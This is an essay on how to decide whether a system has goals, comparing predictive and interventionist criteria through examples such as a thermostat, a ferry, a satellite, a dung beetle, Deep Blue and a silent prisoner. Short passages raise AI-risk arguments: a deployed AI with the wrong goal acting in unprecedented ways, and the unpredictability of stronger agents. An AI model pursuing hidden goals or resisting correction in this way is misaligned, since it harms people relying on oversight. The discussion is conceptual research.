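The experiment can still mislead if the cheese smells different when it is usually on the left. A device with two rules, one for each smell, could then produce the same behaviour as the real mouse. The device description would give the 20 moves a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, and the odds in favour of an agent would drop to about 6 to 1. An apparent adaptation may just be a reaction the mouse already had, so the experimenter would learn more from a change that nothing could have prepared the mouse for.

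A defender of the clockwork mouse could also say that it never cared about cheese and only wants to be on the right-hand square. This fits all 20 moves. To test this claim, the experimenter could make the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25 and the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for. Anything that wanted to be on the right would now head left, but the clockwork mouse still heads right. The defender could then say that it only wants to *head* right, but that is a goal about its own actions, and everything has a goal of that kind.

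### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

Kenton and colleagues also discuss programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Engineers often stop the learning after training, which leaves a fixed policy. The table compares their conclusions with the results of the other tests. An asterisk marks a result we inferred from the test's definition.

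| Test | Rock in the pipe | Thermostat | Frozen learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Undecided* | Borderline | Agent, if its goal is much simpler to describe than its workings |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 1 bit, if it could have been one other size* | 1 bit per decision* | High score where it was trained to do well* |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent, unless we include its designers | Usually not an agent, unless we include its training |
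| Levin's engineering test | No goal to edit* | Passes, because its set point is editable | Depends on whether it takes instructions* |

Kenton and colleagues say that Orseau and colleagues' method might wrongly classify the rock as an agent. But if the rock could have been either of two sizes, the calculation is the same as for the clockwork mouse, and the probability that the rock is an agent stays at one half. The objection applies better to MEG, which gives the rock the highest score available.

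Tests of agency can give very different results for a frozen policy such as the AlphaGo network. For Orseau and colleagues, the network strongly invites the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues would presumably say that it isn't an agent, because it would keep playing its winning moves even if the rules changed so that those moves lost. They count the training process as an agent because it would find different moves. They judge frozen policies this way only in general, since a policy trained in many different environments could learn to recognise which one it is in and adapt without further training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" in AI systems on Kenton and colleagues' account, and says that the conditions for agency in AI research are much looser than those for human agency.

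The thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it doesn't adapt to a reversed heater. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the reversal, so the thermostat and its designers pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems true, but a rock and a plumber also pass together, because a plumber who chooses a rock to block a pipe would choose a bigger one for a wider pipe. Including whoever made or chose a thing explains why it suits its purpose, but doesn't help a thermostat's owner predict what it will do if the heater changes tomorrow.

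The thermostat passes Levin's test of benefit against effort because turning its dial changes its goal, and its behaviour follows. The test from Kenton and colleagues also requires an intervention, but one that changes what the behaviour achieves, such as reversing the heater. We then see whether the system finds another way to reach the same goal. The thermostat fails this second test, so the term "the intervention criterion" is ambiguous unless we specify the kind of intervention.

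Someone who just wants a warmer room needs the thermostat to pass the second test only if the equipment around it might change without her noticing. An engineer could build one that passes by having it check whether the room gets warmer after it closes the switch and, if the room gets colder instead, do the opposite from then on. This would take one more measurement and one more rule. The thermostat would then meet Kenton and colleagues' definition for that change, but few people would think the extra rule had made it an agent.

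## Goal models that predict well but suggest no new interventions

The mouse and its clockwork copy behaved identically until someone moved the cheese, so a record of their earlier behaviour could not have shown which of them would adapt. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains more generally what such records leave out by sorting questions about causes into three layers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these layers to seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, doing covers whether an aspirin will cure my headache, and imagining covers whether the headache, now gone, would have gone without the aspirin I took.

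Suppose a ferry sails each morning to the north harbour or the south harbour, about equally often. A screen on the bridge shows the name of one harbour, and in a thousand crossings the ferry has always gone to that one. The goal-level model "it is trying to reach the harbour on the screen" has never been wrong. There are at least two possible explanations. The autopilot may read the screen, or the captain may toss a coin each morning, enter the result into the autopilot, and then type the same name on the screen for the crew. The thousand crossings fit both explanations equally well, so they don't show what would happen if a passenger secretly changed the screen to "south". The ferry would go south with probability 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

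Bareinboim and colleagues prove that an observer with only a record always faces this problem. For any causal model, some other model fits all the same observations but disagrees about the result of an intervention. In one of their constructions, a single hidden cause determines every variable the observer can see, much like the captain's coin. More data of the same kind or a faster computer would not help. Experiments, in turn, almost never settle every question about what would have happened under different conditions. If someone drew a causal model at random, the probability that experiments could do so for that model would be zero. For example, no experiment can show whether the particular patients who died without a drug would have survived with it.

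Causal inference is possible despite the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. People can often work out the effect of an intervention by combining a record with assumptions about what affects what, but someone has to supply those assumptions. An electrician who knows that no cable runs from the screen to the autopilot can tell, without touching either, that changing the screen won't affect the autopilot. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of doubling a price. Old sales figures alone can't show what will happen, because customers may behave differently at the new price.

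A goal-level model makes such assumptions, for example that the ferry would go elsewhere if the screen showed a different name. To test them, an investigator has to depart from the conditions she has already seen. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tries to measure how far she has to depart when models agree about a whole history but not about interventions. For the ferry the departure is small, since showing a few false names on the screen would be enough.

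### What makes a goal a cause

Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, contrasts theories on which a cause must make a difference to its effect with theories about the process connecting the two. On his own account, which is of the first kind, the autopilot's destination setting explains where the ferry goes if changing the setting would change where it goes. We can know this without tracing the signal to the rudder.

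The philosopher John Campbell applies the same idea to the mind. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, he asks how a person's reasons can be causes, and whether looking for psychological causes requires looking for mechanisms. *campbell's causal control criteria* (2009), a blog post about a talk he gave in Oxford, describes his notion of a *control variable*, with the volume of a sound as an example. By turning a radio's volume knob, a listener can make the sound louder or quieter by about as much as she likes, without losing the station. She could also change the volume by kicking the radio, but she couldn't choose the result, and she might break something else.

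For a goal to be a control variable in this sense, it has to meet three conditions:

- It could have had a different value while the system's sensors and ways of acting stayed the same.
- Setting it to different values would lead the system to correspondingly different end states.
- The system would reach the new end state from various starting points and past some obstacles. Otherwise the change has only replaced one fixed movement with another.

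The ferry's destination setting meets all three, but the screen doesn't if the captain types the name by hand, even though it predicts the destination just as well.

Critics object that nobody can change a goal without also changing its physical basis. The ferry's destination setting, for example, consists of electric charges in a memory chip. An intervention is supposed to change one variable without directly disturbing the other causes of the outcome, but changing the destination also changes the charges, which are a cause of how the rudder moves. Critics can therefore say that a supposed intervention on the goal is really an intervention on the charges, and that the goal itself has no effect on the rudder.

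The interventionist can reply that an experimenter only needs to hold fixed what can vary separately from what she is changing. She can change the destination and keep the engine speed the same. She can't change the destination and keep every charge the same, because on this ferry the destination setting consists of those charges. She therefore doesn't need to hold the charges fixed. She can also keep the goal and change its physical basis. If she replaces the chip with a card punched for the same harbour, the ferry still goes there, and if she punches the card for the other harbour, the ferry goes there instead. Unlike a description in terms of charges, a description in terms of destinations covers both the chip and the card.

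Levin reports a biological result of this kind on the Levin Lab page. His group can use many different ion channels and types of ion and get the same effect on what cells build, as long as the voltage is right. He calls the voltage "a coarse-grained master variable". This is a good reason to describe the intervention by its voltage rather than by the protein it acts on. But voltage is also a physical quantity, and a biologist could use it as a control variable without mentioning goals. To show that a voltage pattern specifies a goal, she would also have to show that the cells reach the corresponding shape from different starting points.

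People's goals are harder to change in isolation. Eronen argues in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation* that psychological interventions are likely to be "fat-handed and soft". A fat-handed intervention changes things besides its target. A soft one influences the target without cutting it off from its usual causes. If you tell a man that there is no coffee left, you may change his mood as well as his belief, and checking the pot can still change that belief.

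According to *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman 2018), Campbell thinks that the interventionist account needs amending for psychology because it requires interventions to be surgical. Surgically setting a woman's intention would override her own reasons for having it, whereas persuading her relies on those reasons. If Eronen and Campbell are right, Levin's axis runs from systems whose goals we can set surgically, like the thermostat, to systems that we influence best by methods that are far from surgical. An intervention criterion that accepted only surgical changes would therefore work worst for people, the clearest agents we know.

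### Fitting by accident

A dung beetle with a ball of dung heads in a straight line away from the pile, where other beetles might steal the ball. It keeps its course over stones, through grass and even across an experimenter's hand. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea imagine a beetle that instead leaves the pile by a built-in series of muscle contractions and footfalls. On smooth ground nobody could tell the two beetles apart, and "it wants to get away from the pile" would predict what both do. But if something turned the preset beetle halfway round, it would walk back to the pile.

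The real beetle recovers because it steers by polarized light in the sky. Experimenters tested this by fitting beetles with head shields that blocked their view of the sky, and the shielded beetles could not find their way out.

If we count only predictions about undisturbed walks on smooth ground, the preset beetle meets the predictive criterion as well as the real one does. It fails the intervention criterion, since no change to the light would turn it. It also fails the predictive criterion if the predictions must hold after the beetle is knocked off course, which seems the right result. The goal-level model is more useful for the real beetle, because the model includes what the beetle knows as well as what it wants. Someone who knows that the beetle steers by polarized light could try to steer it with an artificial pattern of that light.

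A shielded beetle goes nowhere in particular, as one would expect of an animal that wants to leave but can't tell which way to go. Its behavior therefore counts only against goal models that leave out what information the beetle has.

The same question matters for AI systems. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends Dennett's approach as an account of what we mean when we call such a system an agent. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that arguments about extinction from AI usually predict that a deployed system will do something unprecedented because it has the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that the system's behaviour so far fits the intentional stance, Shah asks, why expect it to keep fitting in a situation unlike any that people have observed?

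jbkjr answers that we can require the model to hold in new situations. To build a model that does, we would need further assumptions about how the system works inside, and we would have to hope that they are true. Shah agrees. So a predictor who sets herself this harder task may have to learn some of the mechanism after all, which raises the price of the goal-level model.

### When physics already covers everything

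Unlike models that fit by accident, some goal-level models keep predicting well however conditions change, yet they suggest no new interventions. Levin gives the example of an engineer building a roller coaster. She has to find a way to get the car up the hill, but not down, because the car does that "autonomously". Levin concludes on the Levin Lab page that following an energy gradient is the simplest kind of goal and is "not 0" on the scale. He also credits bowling balls with tiny goals because they obey least-action laws.

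A least-action law makes a ball sound surprisingly thoughtful. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. A physicist can consider many ways of making that trip, say all the curves

h = a · t(2 − t)

where h is the height in metres at time t and a larger value of a means a higher throw. For each curve she takes the energy of motion minus the energy of height and adds it up over the flight. The total is called the *action*. For each kilogram of ball it comes to

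(4/3)(a² − 9.8a)

This is smallest when a = 4.9, so the ball should rise 4.9 metres, and it does. It is as if the ball had compared all the ways of arriving on time and picked the cheapest. (In general, physicists require only that tiny changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged, so "least" is not always accurate.)

Newton's laws give the same answer as the least-action method. A ball that leaves the hand at 9.8 metres per second and slows by 9.8 metres per second every second will stop after one second, 4.9 metres up. The two methods also agree about interventions, such as throwing the ball on the Moon. Physicists often find the least-action method more convenient for complicated machinery, but it doesn't make the ball sensitive to where anyone wants it to land. The physicist put the time and place of the catch into her calculation, and the ball doesn't adjust if the catcher moves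 his hand.

The roller coaster car is no better at dealing with obstacles. Without a motor, a car that starts from rest at 30 metres can't get over a second hill of 31 metres, and it won't back up to take a longer run. If the engineer wants it to stop somewhere else, she can make the track lowest there. "It wants to get to the lowest point" suggests this intervention, but so does "things roll downhill", which is just as short and gives the same predictions. The goal-level model therefore earns almost no credit on either criterion if we compare it with the best rival model, as Dennett did with the lectern.

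Levin could fairly reply that by "not 0" he meant almost no credit. He uses "goal" for work that an engineer can leave a system to do unsupervised, but a shelf also holds up books unsupervised. If everything scores above zero, only higher scores are informative. Levin's definition of an *agent*, on the same page, is stricter. An agent takes measurements, compares them with a set point and tries to reduce the difference. The car does none of this, so by Levin's definitions it has a very small goal and is not an agent.

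Babcock and McShea draw the same line for a different reason. They count a rock falling in a well as minimally goal-directed, because the gravitational field directs it towards the bottom. But they deny that it is an agent to any significant degree, because it controls no part of itself. They take agency to be internal control, where both the thing directing and the thing directed are inside the system. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current is carrying one of them out, while the other is swimming away from some noisy children. Only the second is moving as an agent, because her own wish for quiet directs her muscles.

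This requirement fills a gap in the three conditions for a control variable. If we move a bowl a metre to the left, the marble in it comes to rest a metre to the left, wherever in the bowl we release it. The bowl's position very reliably controls where the marble ends up, but it isn't the marble's goal, because the bowl is outside the marble. Someone could reply that the system is the marble and the bowl together. Babcock and McShea admit that it can be hard to say where an individual ends, and we can't apply their test until we have decided.

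Their way of measuring *degrees* of agency is harder to accept. They say that a bacterium swimming up a food gradient has less agency than one swimming where there is no gradient, because the gradient partly controls its movement. For the same reason, a beetle has more agency with its eyes covered. Yet a goal-level model of a bacterium is most useful when there is a gradient. An observer can then predict roughly where the bacterium will go, and an experimenter can lead it somewhere else by moving the food. Without a gradient, the model predicts only that the bacterium will wander.

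Babcock and McShea also ascribe some agency to hurricanes, because the large rotating mass of air directs the eye and the eye wall inside it. They may be right about the structure, but it is no reason to forecast a hurricane by ascribing goals to it. Internal control seems to be a requirement for agency rather than a measure of how much agency something has.

### Goals out of reach

The two criteria conflict most when the goal-level model is right but nobody can use it to intervene. Suppose a satellite keeps its antenna pointed at a town on Earth, using the stars to find its direction and small thrusters to turn. Then its radio receiver fails. Engineers on the ground can still listen to it and watch it correct itself whenever a speck of dust knocks it off target. They know exactly where it will point next, but they can't change the direction stored in its memory or fool its star sensor.

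By the predictive criterion, the satellite is as much of an agent as it was before, about as much as a good thermostat. If the intervention criterion concerns what people can do, the satellite stopped being an agent when its receiver failed. If an engineer found a year later that an old backup receiver still worked on another frequency, the satellite would become an agent again. Nothing on board would have changed, because on this reading the satellite's status depends on what the engineers can do.

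Levin describes a real case with the same structure. The gene *Pax6* can trigger eye growth, but when biologists use it to prompt a frog embryo, only one region near the front seems able to respond. According to Levin, bioelectric prompts can make almost any tissue in the embryo grow an eye, even gut or tail. The gut presumably had this ability before anyone found the right prompt.

Levin replies that we only ever have estimates of a system's intelligence. In TAME, he writes that these estimates "say as much about the observer and their limitations" as about the system, and he expects new data and concepts to change them. On the laboratory's page, he goes further and says that competency has no "unique, objective, correct value" and reflects only the agency that some observer has been able to detect.

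The first part of the reply is sensible, because any judgement about a strange piece of tissue should be open to revision. But the second part conflicts with Levin's own warning about underestimating systems, since it leaves nothing for an observer to underestimate. The gut tissue experiments are interesting because the tissue could have made an eye all along.

Levin might prefer to treat agency as relative to the observer's tools, much as a cliff can be climbable for someone with a rope and not for someone without one, with neither of them mistaken. This view is coherent, and it suits a doctor who has to choose a treatment from the drugs now available. It works less well for the satellite. Suppose a second control room knew about the backup frequency from the start. Its engineers would agree with the first team about where the satellite is pointing, how it corrects itself and what its memory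 contains. The two teams would differ only in what they could do about it. Saying that the satellite has a goal for one team but not for the other adds a disagreement that neither team would recognize. Specifying the tools in advance would give both teams the same verdict, but that verdict would still depend on who chose the tools.

The alternative is to count possible interventions instead of available ones, as interventionists about causation do. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes causal relationships as "potentially exploitable for purposes of manipulation and control". The Moon causes tides even though nobody can move it. On this view, the satellite likewise has a goal throughout, because it would point somewhere else if the number in its memory were different.

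Not every possible intervention should count. With enough skill and material, someone could rebuild a rock as a satellite, but that is no reason to ascribe agency to the rock. We should count only interventions that change a system's goal, or the information it acts on, and leave the rest of its machinery alone. Some systems will still give a mixed result. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a particular sugar only because its receptors bind that sugar and no other sugar. To make it seek something else, one would have to change the receptors, which are also its sensors, so perhaps no possible intervention edits its goal alone. An experimenter can still mislead it with a harmless chemical that binds to the same receptors. The bacterium therefore passes on information and fails on goal editing, which seems a fair description of it.

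Counting possible interventions also makes the criterion harder to apply. Levin wanted a test that anyone could carry out at the bench, and nobody can carry out an intervention without the tool for it. Until that tool exists, the evidence has to come from prediction. Specks of dust disturb the satellite's antenna, and the engineers infer a stored direction because the antenna keeps returning to it. That is still the better way to decide whether the satellite has a goal. Whether anyone can edit the goal this year is a separate question, though it may well matter more to someone planning a budget.

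### Goals chosen to fit

An investigator can also get a perfect fit by choosing the goal after she has seen the behaviour. Suppose she watches a cluster of cells make ten choices between left and right, and she has a list of 1,000 goals that it might have. Each goal implies some sequence of ten choices, and there are 1,024 possible sequences. If the cells are really moving at random, and the goals on her list imply sequences that are unrelated to one another, the probability that at least one goal fits perfectly is

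1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62

So she will probably find a goal that accounts for everything she saw, but it will predict the next ten choices no better than a coin flip would.

Specifying which of 1,000 goals she has picked takes about 10 bits, as many as writing down the ten choices directly, so using the goal doesn't shorten the description. Her model will pass a predictive criterion that counts only correct answers, but not one that also counts the bits needed to specify the goal. McGregor and colleagues' proof that every deterministic behaviour fits some goal is the extreme case, where the list is long enough to include a goal for every such behaviour.

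She can use this trick to meet the intervention criterion too, because even a made-up goal suggests interventions. Suppose she tries 100 of them and each has a 3% chance of working for reasons unrelated to her model. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, so a single success is weak evidence for her model unless she also reports the failures.

### Predictions that have to survive interventions

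Much of the disagreement so far came from applying the predictive criterion too loosely. If predictions must also hold when someone intervenes, the preset beetle fails both tests, and so does a goal picked to fit ten random choices. A goal model of the roller coaster car adds almost nothing on either test. The satellite passes both once we count possible interventions. So the two criteria might be one criterion that people have applied with different amounts of care.

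There is a good argument for this view. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, a paper that combines Dennett's approach with the interventionist account of causes, illustrates the stance with Jim, who wants coffee. There is a fresh pot in the kitchen, so Jane predicts that he will go there. Now suppose that Jane wants the kitchen to herself. If her model predicts what Jim would do after various changes, she can use it to choose one. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.8 that he will stay away if she tells him the pot is empty, 0.9 if she carries the pot out to the garden, and 0.05 if she only shuts the kitchen door, she will carry the pot out.

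In symbols, she picks the action x for which P(y | do(x)) is highest, where y is the result she wants. Every correct prediction of the form "if you do x, y will happen" is also an instruction for getting y. The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues would no longer limit someone who had all such predictions, because she would already know what her actions would bring about.

Finding the right instruction can still take a long time. Twenty on/off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. If a model takes a minute to predict the result of each setting, checking them all takes about two years. A goal-level model may let an investigator start from the result she wants and work backwards, as the ferry's owner does when he enters "south" without considering every movement of the rudder.

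But the predictive criterion already takes effort into account, and it is as reasonable to use a model to answer "what would make the ferry go south?" as "what will the ferry do next?" If we count the effort of answering both questions, a model that helps people find interventions gets a better predictive score because it does so. A defender of the predictive criterion can then claim nearly everything that Levin wants from a goal-level model, including the saving in effort.

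A model can assign probabilities only to changes in the variables it contains. If Jane's model of the ferry includes the captain, the screen and the autopilot, it can't assign a probability to a false navigation signal until somebody adds the signal. Someone who thinks of the ferry as trying to get somewhere might add it sooner, because anything trying to get somewhere must have a way of telling where it is.

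## Control without detailed prediction, and agents that resist control

The satellite's engineers knew where its antenna would point but couldn't make it point anywhere else. More often, people can get the result they want from someone or something without knowing how it will come about. If they can steer a system by its goals but can't predict what it will do next, it seems to meet the intervention criterion and fail the predictive one.

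### Knowing who will win

*Intentional Systems* describes a person playing a chess computer that is too complicated to predict from its program or its circuits. Dennett thinks her best hope of beating it is to work out the most rational move in its position and expect it to make that move. This can fail if the position has no single best move, or if the computer is better than she is at finding good moves. It can also fail if she doesn't know what information the computer has, which could include facts about her, such as that she can't see four moves ahead.

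A chess player can never predict every move of a much stronger opponent using only her own skill at chess. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website that explains ideas about AI, gives the reason. If she could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. A reader of a companion article, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, asks whether someone could do all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand on paper. In principle she could, but then she could also use the paper to play as well as Deep Blue, only very slowly.

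In his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a weak chess player like himself can know about a strong one. He would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because for either player he can only guess the best move he can find himself. Yet he believes that Kasparov is better, so he predicts that a game between the two will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to those positions.

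Suppose an observer guesses Kasparov's next move correctly one time in three. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is then 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about one in 12 billion billion. The observer can still be 90% sure that Kasparov will win.

This matters for any predictive test that scores a system move by move. A weak chess player's guesses probably match another weak player's moves more often than they match Kasparov's. If she scored both by her own guesses, the other weak player would look more purposeful than Kasparov. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by using how good each option is, but anyone applying it to Kasparov would need to evaluate chess positions at least as well as he does.

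### Getting to the airport

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. If the route has 20 junctions and the driver can go left, right or straight on at each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. Yudkowsky needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. He doesn't even need to know where the drive starts.

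That is enough to delegate the drive, just as a trainer can leave pigeons to sort videos without knowing which features the pigeons use. It is also enough to change the destination. If the passenger remembers that he left his passport at the hotel, he says so, and the car goes there by a route he couldn't have described.

He controls where the car goes without predicting its route in detail, but he still relies on a prediction. He mentions the passport because he expects the car to go to the hotel if he does. So the drive counts against the predictive criterion only if the criterion requires predicting the car's turns as well as its destination. Dennett didn't require that. His Earthling predicted that a car would arrive with two people and a bottle of wine, and only the Martian predicted its route.

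A passenger who would object to his friend driving on the pavement has to predict that his friend won't do it, as well as that they'll arrive, but he still needn't know which turns his friend will take. *Vinge's Principle* applies this point to agents that build other agents. The builder has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense or do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety. Such a result needn't prevent anyone from delegating a task, but it makes knowing the system's aims more important, because nobody can check every step in advance.

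### Coins and a random player

We can also predict the overall result of some processes that have no goal. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion thread about Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter notes that he can't predict a single toss of a fair coin but can be confident that about half of many tosses will be heads. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads is between 450 and 550 more than 99% of the time. The commenter suggests dropping the idea that unpredictable steps have anything to do with intelligence. He is right, because a driver is still trying to reach the airport even if the passenger can predict every turn.

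Unlike the coin, the driver corrects for disturbances. If the first 100 tosses all come up heads, the expected total rises from 500 to 550, because later tosses don't compensate for the early ones. If a closed road forces the driver to turn the wrong way, he makes up for it later, and the passenger still expects to reach the airport.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show another difference. In each position, you give a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

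Suppose on every turn you give a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders, because one of them might be a brilliant sacrifice. If Deep Blue makes such a move, it has probably found something you missed, so you should expect a worse result for yourself than before. RandomBlue makes such moves by chance, and has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 turns.

You can calculate the likely number of heads from the probabilities of the individual tosses, but you can't predict the winner of the chess game from the probabilities you give to Deep Blue's moves. RandomBlue's moves have the same probabilities, yet would probably lead to a different result. The goal-level model therefore adds a prediction that your forecasts of single moves don't contain. According to Arbital, this is possible only because your computing power is limited, and an observer who could calculate every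 possible continuation wouldn't need the goal-level model.

### Control without a goal-level model

A weak player can also beat Deep Blue by unplugging it and waiting for its time to run out. Dennett says a chess computer's opponent can take the intentional stance towards it, its redesigner can take the design stance, and its repairman can take the physical stance. The player needs only a repairman's knowledge to unplug the computer, and unplugging would also stop a toaster.

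Force gives control over people without detailed prediction of what they will do. Two guards can carry a man into a courtyard whether or not he wants to go, just as they could carry a lectern. Anaesthesia gives even more control. An anaesthetist decides when a patient stops moving and roughly when he will wake up, but while the patient is unconscious, nobody can change what he does by giving him reasons or information. Control of this kind is therefore not evidence that a person has goals, since it is greatest when he is unconscious.

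A single gene that triggers an organ is a harder case. A biologist who switches on *Pax6* in the right tissue can get an eye without knowing how to build one, much as if she had asked the cells for it. She could have found the gene, though, by testing one gene after another, without supposing that the cells aim at anything. On the Levin Lab page, Levin says that some bioelectric signals are simple triggers for "build whatever goes here" and contain almost no information about how to build it. He also says that signals from a wasp embryo cause leaf cells to build a gall, a complex growth that looks nothing like a normal leaf.

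A small signal with a large, complicated result shows that the system itself produces most of that result, but not that it is working towards a goal. A skier can release an avalanche with one turn. Levin says in TAME that a signal with very little energy can change a sophisticated agent massively because the agent treats it as information. That may be true of the agent, but a large response to a weak signal isn't enough to show it, since a spark can set off gunpowder, which doesn't treat the spark as information.

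### Messages and levers

The intervention criterion should therefore count control in favor of a goal-level model only if the control works through the system's goals or information. One way to check this is to convey the same information by different physical means. Suppose a man leaves a building when somebody shouts "Fire!" He also leaves if he reads the warning in a note or hears it in another language he knows, but stays if somebody shouts "Five!" just as loudly. He may also ignore a shout of "Fire!" if he knows that a drill is due.

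Levin relies on the same idea when he says that the best control ignores the details of the many ways a message can be sent. For example, he presents evidence that different ion channels have the same effect.

The check needs a further condition, because different anaesthetics also have much the same effect as one another, and so do ropes, handcuffs and locked doors. The anaesthetics all suppress brain activity and the restraints all block movement, so we can describe what each group has in common without mentioning information. The shout and the note share no such simple physical property, and the shortest description of what they have in common is that the man learns about a fire from both.

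The thermostat does poorly by this standard, because the lamp and the hot-water bottle both keep its heater off by warming the sensor. Different ways of triggering eye formation could likewise all work by switching on the same gene. To credit a goal-level model, a biologist would have to show that no such common step explains the result just as simply.

### Agents that refuse

Some agents raise the opposite worry, that control is too hard to achieve. Suppose an interrogator wants a prisoner to name his friends. She offers him money, better food and an early release, then threatens him with a longer sentence, but he says nothing.

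We could measure how controllable a system is, for some result *y*, as the difference between the highest and lowest values of P(*y* | do(*x*)) over all the actions *x* that someone could take. The difference is close to 1 for a heater whose thermostat has a working dial, close to 0 for the prisoner naming his friends, and exactly 0 for the lectern. If we ranked agents by this number, the thermostat would come first and the prisoner would be almost level with the lectern.

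An opponent who anticipates manipulation is hard to control. Suppose a woman hides a coin in her left or right hand and pays you £1 if you guess which. If anything you said made her favour one hand, you could exploit it, so she ignores what you say and picks a hand at random, with equal probability. P(left | do(*x*)) is then 1/2 for any statement *x* you make to her, and a record of her choices looks like a record of coin tosses.

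Now raise the payment for finding the coin in her left hand to £2. If she uses her left hand with probability *p*, you win £2*p* per round on average by always guessing left and £(1 − *p*) by always guessing right. To keep your best result as low as possible, she makes the two equal:

2*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/3

She now uses her left hand a third of the time, while a coin toss would still give left half the time. Nothing you say affects her choice in a single round, but she responds to the new stakes in the way that best serves her aim.

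The prisoner's behaviour also changes when his information does. If he learns there is a microphone in his cell, he will stop whispering to his cellmate. Even an agent that resists every attempt to make it do a particular thing must respond to some changes in its information and circumstances to pursue a goal in a changing world.

### Knowing what an agent will resist

A defender of the intervention criterion can reply that knowing what the prisoner will resist is useful, because the interrogator can stop wasting money on bribes and the prisoner's friends can leave their plans unchanged. But the rule "he never talks" is enough for both purposes, and like the rule "it stays where it is" for the lectern, it doesn't mention goals.

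The goal-level model deserves credit when it implies an intervention that this rule doesn't. If the prisoner is silent to protect his sister, he may talk once he learns that she has escaped abroad. A letter from her or a photograph of her in a foreign newspaper might persuade him, and so might a forgery of either. If he is silent because he thinks informing is wrong, none of these will help. The interrogator had tried all the inducements she could think of, but she hadn't tried changing what he believed about the people he was protecting.

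People can also use an agent's resistance to control it without modeling its goals. Dennett gives the example of an asylum attendant manipulating a patient who is obsessively "countersuggestive", meaning he tends to do the opposite of what people suggest. An attendant who wants him to eat could tell him not to. Dennett counts this as a kind of design stance, because the attendant relies on a known pattern of response rather than on what would be rational for the patient to do. The patient is easy to control even though he resists every suggestion. If he noticed the trick and began to eat only when he was hungry, he would be harder to control, and the intentional stance would work better on him.

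The reply succeeds in the prisoner's case if the goal-level model shows why he resists and what would change his mind, not just what he refuses.

### When control gives way to conversation

Levin answers differently, because he thinks that towards the human end of the axis, control gives way to changing one another's minds. On this view, the prisoner's resistance doesn't count against his agency, because obedience is the wrong measure of it.

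This is a good description of how people should deal with one another, but it is less useful as a test of agency. A novel or a view from a mountain can change someone's mind, though neither is an agent. In a conversation, what the other person says next also depends on what we have just told her. We can test for that dependence only by varying what we tell her, which is again an intervention on her information.

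Levin has a better reply in his account of persuasion. He says that a system at the far end of the axis must be able to understand arguments and be moved by them, "not merely triggered by signals". Such a system should also reject bad arguments. A man who accepts ten good arguments and ten bad ones is easier to control than a man who accepts only the good ones, but he responds less well to reasons. Levin also says that some agents can change their own responses to stimuli through practice, as a person might train herself to ignore flattery. Resistance of this kind should therefore count in favour of placing an agent further along the axis.

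Levin's ratio doesn't capture this, because no method gives the interrogator any control over whether the prisoner talks. She could instead ask which methods work on him when he has no reason to resist. If someone explained that he had an abscess, he would probably see a dentist, without anyone having to rewire him or train him with rewards. That places him at the human end of the axis, but it doesn't help her get the names.

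### Three properties that can come apart

These cases involve three properties that the phrase "prediction and control" does not distinguish. A system is *controllable* with respect to a result if someone can bring about or prevent that result by any means. It is *sensitive to interventions on its goals and information* if changing its goals or information would change its behaviour in a way that suits its goals. It is *predictable from its goals* if someone can use a goal-level model to forecast its behaviour at a stated level of detail.

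| System | Controllable | Sensitive to interventions on goals and information | Predictable from its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised patient | Yes, by the dose | Not until he wakes | No |
| Driver to the airport | Yes, by asking | Yes | The destination, but not the turns |
| Deep Blue, for a weak opponent | By pulling the plug | Yes | The likely winner, but few of the moves |
| Silent prisoner | His location, but not his speech | Yes | Largely, if we know why he is silent |
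| Woman hiding the coin | Only through the stakes | Yes | How often she uses each hand, but not single choices |
| Satellite with a dead receiver | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preset beetle | Yes, by turning it round | No | Only while nothing disturbs it |

For Deep Blue, sensitivity to information means that if an operator entered the wrong position, it would look for the best move in that position. A weak opponent without access to the keyboard can't exploit this, and even with access she couldn't predict the move. A grandmaster or an operator could do more with Deep Blue than she can, but all three would be dealing with the same machine, just as the two control rooms deal with the same satellite.

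## Whether goal models have led to new interventions in regeneration research

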